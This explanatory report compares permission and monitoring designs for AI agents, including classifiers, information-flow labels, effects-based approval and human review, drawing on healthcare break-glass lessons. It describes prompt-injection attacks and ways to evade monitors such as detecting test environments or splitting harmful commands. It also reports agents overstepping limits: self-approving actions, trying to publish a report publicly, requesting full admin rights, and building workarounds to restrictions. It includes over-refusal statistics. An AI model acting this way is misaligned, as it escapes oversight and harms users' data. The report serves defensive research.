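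Auto-review is also a form of design C. The sandbox allows some actions without review, and the reviewer can allow others that the sandbox would block. If the reviewer approved everything, the agent could take any action it was able to request. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide "deterministic guarantees".

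Like auto mode, Auto-review stops an agent after three consecutive denials. It also stops one after 10 denials in its last 50 reviews. After a denial, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox rules instead of making the reviewer more permissive. The Linux maintainers gave similar advice. A rule that permits one testing command prevents false denials of that command every time, and a person can read exactly what it allows.

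## Experiments on alternative permission designs

Auto mode and Auto-review both let a model approve actions that no fixed rule permits. Researchers have tested other designs that limit what the model can grant, track data with ordinary code, or show the model what a command does before it decides whether to allow the command.

### A role ceiling and a task classifier

Noyan's proposed design for office agents grants a permission only if three checks all allow it. Each department has a fixed maximum set of permissions. A classifier predicts from the user's request which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as querying the database or emailing outsiders. Fixed rules then remove one permission from each pair that would be dangerous together.

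*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested the design on a fictional software company with six departments. A language model generated 600 employee requests and, in a separate step, labelled each with the fewest permissions it needed. The classifier, a small language model, was trained on 500 of these requests and tested on the other 100.

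Granting a permission that the task doesn't need counts here as a false permission, even if the agent never misuses it. High-risk permissions carry 3 points, medium-risk 2 and low-risk 1, so an agent with all 15 permissions has a total of 31 points. The classifier needs more confidence to grant a riskier permission.

| Confidence required (high / medium / low risk) | Unneeded permissions, average points per task | Tasks missing a needed permission |
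|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% |
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 22% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% |

The 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 setting did slightly better than a uniform 0.5 on both measures, though false denials differed by one task out of 100. No setting met Noyan's preset standard of fewer than 10% of tasks lacking a needed permission. A much larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came close at 10% to 11%, but at those settings it granted at least 1.12 points of unneeded permissions per task. The most useful change was using a fixed allowlist instead of the classifier for external email. The share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and the remaining grants were more often correct.

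Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, the ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the points, and the ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4%. These percentages count wrongly removed permissions as gains, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. On the test requests, the ceiling blocked a permission the classifier had granted only twice. The task needed the permission both times, so the share of tasks missing a permission they needed rose from 21% to 23%.

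### With the classifier bypassed

On ordinary requests, the ceiling caused two false denials and prevented no false permissions. It matters when somebody manipulates a request so that the classifier grants everything. The agent then holds its whole department ceiling, an average of 22.35 points, compared with 4.85 when the classifier works. The ceiling still limits the agent, but it is high enough that an Engineering agent would keep 26 of the 31 points.

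Noyan calculated these figures from the lists of permissions. All 600 requests were legitimate, and nobody attacked a running agent.

The prohibitions never removed anything while the classifier was working. When the classifier was bypassed, they cut three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6% and left the other three unchanged. They also blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments they affected. One rule forbids combining uploaded files with web requests. Since every agent may read uploaded files, the rule took web access away from agents whose tasks involved no uploaded file. Of the 57 tasks blocked, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but did not test this.

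The prohibition most relevant to the company with the email assistant forbids combining database access with external email. It removed nothing from any ceiling because every department with both permissions was exempt.

### What fixed restrictions cost

Noyan counted missing permissions without running the tasks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under fixed Linux restrictions, with no classifier, and measured the work the agents completed. The strictest policy withheld administrator rights, made system files read-only and limited network access to an approved list of sites.

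Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under that policy. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Withholding administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, often after trying to build a way around the restriction. Few were caused by the agent giving up. Even successful runs used 26% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes and its provider charges for).

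A company can predict much of this drop in task success by running known solutions under the proposed restrictions. On the 50 tasks whose published solution still worked, the success rate barely changed. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The experiment did not measure how much harm the restrictions prevent.

### Labels that the model cannot relax

A limit on which actions an assistant may take can't distinguish a harmless email from one containing a confidential price list if it allows the assistant to send both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that makes this distinction by tracking each piece of data with two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data.

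Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant to read a customer's email and reply with the right product manual. The email contains a hidden instruction to attach the draft price list. In the simplest version of the system, the labels travel as follows:

1. The tool that fetches the email labels it untrusted. The tool that fetches the price list labels it readable by employees only.
2. Everything the model reads goes into its context, which takes the strictest combination of the labels. One untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. If one document is readable by A, B and C and another by B, C and D, only B and C may read the combination.
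3. Any action the model proposes inherits the label of its context.
4. Before the action runs, ordinary code checks the labels. It allows a consequential action only from a trusted context, and allows data to go only to people on its list of readers.

The policy blocks sending the price list on both grounds. It also blocks sending the manual, because the customer's email has made the context untrusted. FIDES reduces such false denials by storing the email in a variable that the planning model can refer to but not read. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and may answer only with a name from a fixed list of products. The policy can accept that answer because it carries so little information. The email can still influence which manual is sent, but it can't add an attachment.

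Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and similar tasks that includes attacks through hostile text. FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES, when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using the same model, GPT-4o, and 16% more with the o1 reasoning model. With the checks off, its task completion was 6.3% lower than the basic agent's. FIDES refused nothing in that comparison, so this loss comes from the extra complexity, not from false denials.

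The guarantee covers the data an action carries, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions. Information-flow types can prevent such inferences, but Costa and colleagues considered that stronger guarantee too restrictive, since it would forbid almost any outside action after the agent had read something confidential. Both approaches require data to be labeled correctly at its source.

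CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work more strictly between two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. An assistant that has read the salary sheet can still send the press release because the release keeps its own tags. *SPA* (2026) contrasts these separate tags with the single label that FIDES gives to the planner's context.

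In Davidovich and colleagues' summary, CaMeL lowers task success by several points and uses 2.8 times as many tokens. The drop includes both false denials and the model's own failures, so it only roughly indicates how often the policy refused legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent that enforces part of CaMeL's policy with a formally verified interpreter. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, some kinds of task required softer defences. The comparison with CaMeL also exposed holes in CaMeL's defences, so the design can still produce false permissions that its rules were supposed to exclude.

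### When labels only get stricter

Any system that always keeps the strictest label will gradually restrict more of its data, a problem called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep on more than 9,000 abstract tasks without running a language model. It measures the share of steps that introduced or carried a sensitive label. This share is only a proxy for false denials, because a policy would refuse just some of those steps.

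Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to each other. With four sensitive steps out of 20, routing everything through one central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with the best arrangement. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but in densely connected systems the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement removes the problem and that systems need a safe way to lower labels.

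*Sightline* (2026) uses a learned method to estimate which inputs affected an output and drops the labels of the rest. In its tests, a policy based on the remaining labels blocked all 34 attack calls. With a sample this small, the actual false-permission rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The method also lets a statistical model lower labels without a verifier.

*APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels but searches for another permitted way to continue when they block an action. Prudentia, the successor to FIDES described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), takes the policy into account when planning, so the agent meets fewer refusals. Both can make denials less disruptive without letting a model relax a label. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another successor, GAAP, which extends the tracking across tasks by recording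 what an agent has already disclosed.

### Judging a command by its effects

Labels don't help much with a shell command that runs unfamiliar code. Two projects may both use the command `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one and the source code in the other. CAPER, the system that Wu and colleagues built and compared with auto mode, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it:

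1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disabled and records what the command does.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and reads of protected files such as stored passwords.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If it refuses, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

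The tests used the 682 programming tasks with a built-in danger and the 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs harmful code. Each system used the same agent model and ran every task once.

| System | 682 tasks: ended in harm | 682 tasks: completed safely | 102 hidden dangers: ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
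| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (safety model) | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (safety model) | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (safety model) | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS (agent reviews its own changes) | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

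Auto mode ran inside Claude Code, which affects how the agent works. When Wu and colleagues kept Claude Code but replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER, the rate of harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. They had corrected what they considered scoring errors in the first benchmark, but CAPER also had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring, at 9.0%.

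The comparison with YoloFS suggests that the timing of the decision and the choice of model that makes it both matter. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. In 36 of the 102 runs the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. CAPER gives similar information to a separate model before the changes become permanent.

On the 102 hidden dangers, observing effects mainly reduced false denials. Without the report, the same approver allowed harm in 17.6% of the tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report, it allowed harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0%. When a model instead predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but 61.8% of the harmless versions were still blocked. Giving the report to a weaker approver reduced its false denials from 53.9% to 4.9% but increased harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

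The 1.0% probably understates how much CAPER hinders ordinary work. On the larger set, safe completion was 8.8 percentage points lower with CAPER than with no approval. The share of tasks in which the agent declined or stopped to ask before doing any harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. All of those tasks contained a danger, so some of the stops were justified, but each began with a development request that a careful agent might have completed.

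CAPER has no ceiling, so if the approver allows everything, every effect inside the container becomes permanent, as in design A. Rolling back a refused command protects only what the snapshot covers. An email can't be unsent, so CAPER has to keep the network closed and judge the attempt to send it. For the company, the report could show that a script read the price list before trying to contact a customer, but the approver would still have to know that the list was confidential.

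### Comparing the designs

The error rates can't be ranked because the experiments counted unneeded permissions for Noyan's design, successful attacks for FIDES and harmed tasks for CAPER. However, Noyan measured a fixed limit and a classifier in the same system. The classifier removed most of the unneeded access on ordinary requests, while the fixed limit provided most of the protection that remained after a bypass. A company that judged each layer only by its effect on ordinary requests would remove the fixed limit and lose that protection when the classifier fails.

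FIDES and CAPER reduced false denials by giving the checkpoint more precise information, not just by making it more lenient. A company could combine the designs by setting a ceiling for each role, checking labels on outgoing data and requiring an effects report for commands, with each check able only to refuse. The combination might produce many false denials, but none of these experiments measured them.

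An adaptive attacker would affect the designs differently. Noyan used no hostile requests, and Wu and colleagues used fixed dangers that didn't respond to the defence, so neither tested this. Wu and colleagues list ways to defeat CAPER, such as code that detects the test environment or delays its harm, a harmful change split across several innocent-looking commands, and text planted in the report to mislead the approver. Rewording an attack can't raise a ceiling or change a label that ordinary code enforces, so an attacker needs a wrong label, an overly generous exception or a bug to get past those designs.

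The workloads were also artificial. Noyan's classifier was trained and tested on the same six fictional departments, so its results may not carry over to a new department, let alone another company. CAPER blocked one of 102 harmless task versions, which is consistent with a true rate of false denials anywhere from 0.2% to 5.3%.

### Rules that ordinary users write

In most of these experiments, researchers also wrote or chose the policies. Users of Claude Code often write their own in a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives the agent instructions in ordinary language. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files collected in August 2026 to find how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting.

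A search for words such as "never" and "must" produced 4,661 candidate rules, and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 candidates, counting a match only if a control covered the whole rule, including its conditions. By that standard, an estimated 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control (95% interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The estimate rose to 14.3% under one practitioner's looser standard and 16.6% with the language model's labels. In a separate check of complete files, the search found only about two-thirds of the security rules, so the estimates apply only to rules the search could find.

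A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets", because these controls check commands and file paths but not file contents. Instructions with conditions are also hard to enforce. For example, a user who wants the agent to publish a package "only when cutting a release" could deny the publishing command, but this would also block every legitimate release.

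A rule without a matching control may still be enforced, since a team may have written its own check. Yan also didn't test whether users had switched on the controls that did match. But the file doesn't show which rules are enforced, and Yan proposes that the software mark the ones that are only advice.

Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 designs they surveyed fully combined low effort for the user, formally defined policies and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For example, if a salesperson writes "never send confidential documents to customers", a fixed control can block a folder or the whole email tool, but the system needs a correct label on every document to enforce the rule as written.

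## How people respond to denials and approval prompts

The case for default deny depends on two assumptions about people. The first is that a false denial does little harm, because the person it stops will complain and somebody will correct the rule. The second is that a person asked to approve an exception will check it before deciding. Evidence from coding assistants, a simulated personal assistant and hospital records casts doubt on both.

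### What reviewers catch

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

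The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Their false-permission rates were therefore 86.4% and 11.0%. Anthropic also counted the commands on which they disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

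If a command needed approval from both the classifier and a person, the system would block 943, six more than the classifier alone. If a person could overturn the classifier's denials, and approved flagged commands as readily as these testers approved unflagged ones, the system would block 137. That number is probably too low, because a warning that the classifier had objected might make people more careful.

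Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

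Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to justify the new default. The testers were working outside their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. An engineer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. But the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, and both should have made it easier to catch. The study tested only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones either reviewer would have refused.

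In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who refuses 3% would mostly be refusing harmless ones. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how people respond to Claude Code's plans for a piece of work, which they reject 39% of the time. Many of those rejections may just be requests for a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangers. But it does show that people will push back when they have a view on the question. A salesperson can judge "send the draft price list to this customer" much better than a command containing a file path.

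Sometimes the user never sees an approval prompt. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself even though the user had chosen the setting "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft without asking. A user who relied on that setting would have believed that a person was checking every such action.

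### From interruptions to broad exceptions

The person who meets a mistaken refusal often has the power to change the rule, and the quickest change is usually a broad one.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also says 5% had allowed every shell command and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. Almost everyone who had written a rule had written one this broad if these are percentages of all active users, or about half if they are percentages of those who had written a rule.

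A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

These figures don't show why people loosened the rules. Some may have been working in disposable environments where a mistake does no harm, and many were avoiding routine prompts rather than a classifier's wrong denials. However, Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Michael and Roesner also cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts often granted more than they needed to. A wrong denial interrupts work at least as much as a prompt does, so it gives people a similar reason to look for a way around the checks.

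The worked example shows how this produces false permissions that the classifier's error rate doesn't include. Under design A, the classifier alone decides 10,000 requests, 200 of them bad. It wrongly allows 20 and wrongly refuses 196. Suppose the sales team gets tired of the refusals and persuades an administrator to exempt its requests, which make up 30% of the total and include the same proportion of bad ones.

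| | Before the exemption | After the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests that skip the classifier | 0 | 60 |
| Bad requests that the classifier misses | 20 of 200 | 14 of 140 |
| False permissions in total | 20 | 74 |
| False denials | 196 | 137 |
| Classifier's measured false-permission rate | 10% | 10% |

The system now allows 37% of bad requests, but anyone watching the classifier's dashboard would see no change except fewer complaints. To find the problem, the company has to measure errors across all requests, including those that never reach the classifier. Under design B, the ceiling would still apply if the sales team were exempt from the classifier, so false permissions could not exceed 20.

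The broad allow rules that auto mode ignores take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

A company that sets its threshold from the costs of the two errors should therefore count later leaks, as well as lost time, in the cost of a false denial. Suppose a leak costs 1,000 and a false denial costs 1 in lost time, but one false denial in 200 leads to an exception that later releases a confidential document. Each false denial then costs 6 on average, and the best threshold falls from about 0.999 to 0.994. A company that ignores this effect may set a threshold so strict that it causes more leaks than it prevents.

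### Rules that users set in advance

People could decide once what an assistant may do instead of answering prompts all day. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly about the trip.

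Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model had decided beforehand which actions needed the participant's approval. In the third, participants began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

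| Design | Overreach actions allowed | Prompts per person | Total time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything | 40.3% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model decides what to ask | 46.1% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules first | 60.4% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The design with rules allowed the most overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its 14.5-point gap with the model's design was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but once the time spent writing rules was included, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the group with rules, which breaks strict randomization, but the result was similar among people recruited earlier.

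Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions until an action came up. These rules sent them prompts for 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 more overreach actions ran under an "allow" rule, while "never" rules stopped 31. The clearest case for a "never" rule was private information, because none of the required actions fell in that category. The rule would have stopped both attempts to read private information without interfering with the day's tasks. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for this category and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they couldn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover.

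People also changed their minds. Before the simulation, participants answered questions about examples of each kind of action. When they later got a prompt to approve an action they had said the assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Even so, participants in all three groups reported feeling strongly in control.

In the second design, the model sent the participant all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 required actions. If the software had refused all ten, it would have allowed no overreach but wrongly refused those three required actions. Overreach actions in that group went ahead only because a participant approved them.

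Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone who sees an offer of $12 travel insurance and accepts it has arguably authorized the purchase, and no real money or data was at stake. But a user's approval authorizes an action only if the user has the right to permit it. If the company allows only public documents to be sent outside, a salesperson's approval doesn't authorize sending out the confidential price list.

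A working version of the third design would also need a classifier to assign each tool to a category. Yan built one with a language model and simulated "never" rules on 120 tools. It failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should not have. Passing low-confidence cases to the user reduced missed blocks to 11% but raised mistaken blocks to 7%. That fallback also depends on the same kind of prompt that participants often approved.

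### When a refusal can harm a patient

A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for an administrator to correct a rule. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis. Many record systems therefore provide break-glass access, named after the pane over a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual form, in which the clinician overrides the normal controls and must give a justification, and the system logs the access for later review.

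Break-glass access removes false denials in emergencies by accepting some false permissions and trying to detect them afterwards. It protects patients only if someone reviews the log or staff believe that someone will. Reviewing the log becomes harder as break-glass access becomes routine.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and found that overrides of the access controls were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or otherwise uninformative.

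A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a study of access control in Norway in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. About 45% of the system's users had done so. Reviewing those 50,000 records at ten minutes each would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

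Australia's national system, My Health Record, had far fewer overrides but still struggled to review them. Patients can restrict access to their records with a code, and healthcare providers can override the restriction when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The override doesn't reveal deleted information, documents the patient has hidden or the patient's personal notes.

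The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) found that monthly use of the override for restricted records rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Only 8.2% of those uses involved a record with restrictions. Ordinary access would apparently have worked for the rest, so most of the overrides a reviewer had to examine were unnecessary. The auditors concluded that staff needed more training.

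The agency running the system asked for a written explanation of every override. Some providers never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. By the time the auditors reported, neither the agency nor the providers had referred any of these cases to the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC).

The regulator later surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies, all of which had used the override in 2022. OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access* (2024) reports that 65% of those who answered the question said their organization had not used it that year. Only 28% kept a record of each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Almost half of those with a written policy on keeping such records didn't keep them. Sixty-five organizations said they used the override when the patient had consented, although they should then ask the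 patient for the code.

Australia recorded 6,557 overrides in 2022, or about 18 a day. A small team could check that many, so volume alone can't explain the weak oversight. Most of the organizations surveyed had not made anyone responsible for reviewing overrides, or had not noticed that there were any to review.

The company's email assistant is a poor candidate for break-glass access, because a delayed email rarely injures anyone. The prospect of an audit also won't deter an outsider who has taken control of the assistant. If the company wants an override for urgent cases, only named employees should be able to use it, and it should not give access to files such as the salary sheet.

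### Making a denial cheaper

Making refusals easier to deal with can reduce the pressure for broad exceptions without allowing more bad requests. Researchers have tested few of the measures below, so the case for them rests mostly on the failures just described.

A refusal should come with a reason that the person can act on. A salesperson who reads "This file has no label" knows to get the file labelled, whereas one who reads "access denied" may look for another way to send it. A reason can also help an attacker, so the checkpoint should report the missing evidence and not the score or the phrase that triggered the refusal. The reasons people give for overriding a refusal are also useful. Rostad and Edsberg found that when hospital staff gave informative reasons for an override, those reasons showed which needs the ordinary rules should have covered. Choosing from a menu of standard reasons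 is quicker but loses that information.

Offering a safe alternative also helps, particularly with an AI agent, which may otherwise invent an unsafe one. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, when the safe alternative was a narrower role. The company's checkpoint could offer to send the email without its attachment or to submit the document to the verifier. Either option has to pass the same checks as any other request.

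An exception should cover as little as possible and expire. Permission to send one document to one customer until Friday solves the salesperson's problem, while a rule that opens the whole folder also exposes everything else in it. In My Health Record, emergency access lasts at most five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency. Of the 21 proposed AI systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also found that old sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept their access to a folder, and they found no way to revoke it within the app. Very short grants add to users' fatigue, because each expiry brings back a prompt.

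For reversible actions, Yan suggests a countdown during which the user can cancel, with an option to undo the action afterwards. This avoids a prompt, but the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, even if nobody is watching. A countdown therefore amounts to default allow and doesn't suit an email containing a confidential file.

Somebody should also review repeated denials for a common cause. In the worked example, design B refuses 490 good requests, 300 of which are outside the ceiling. If many of those 300 come from the Brochures folder, one checked addition to the allowlist could fix them all without any salesperson having to ask for an exception. Yan proposes something similar for prompts. When a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could suggest a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients.

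Repeated denials or approvals alone aren't a reason to relax a rule, since an attacker who keeps trying also produces repeated denials, and people who approve out of habit may never have checked the requests. The reviewer should verify each new entry separately, without the pressure of a waiting customer. The company can check the reviewers by occasionally planting requests they ought to refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many they approve.
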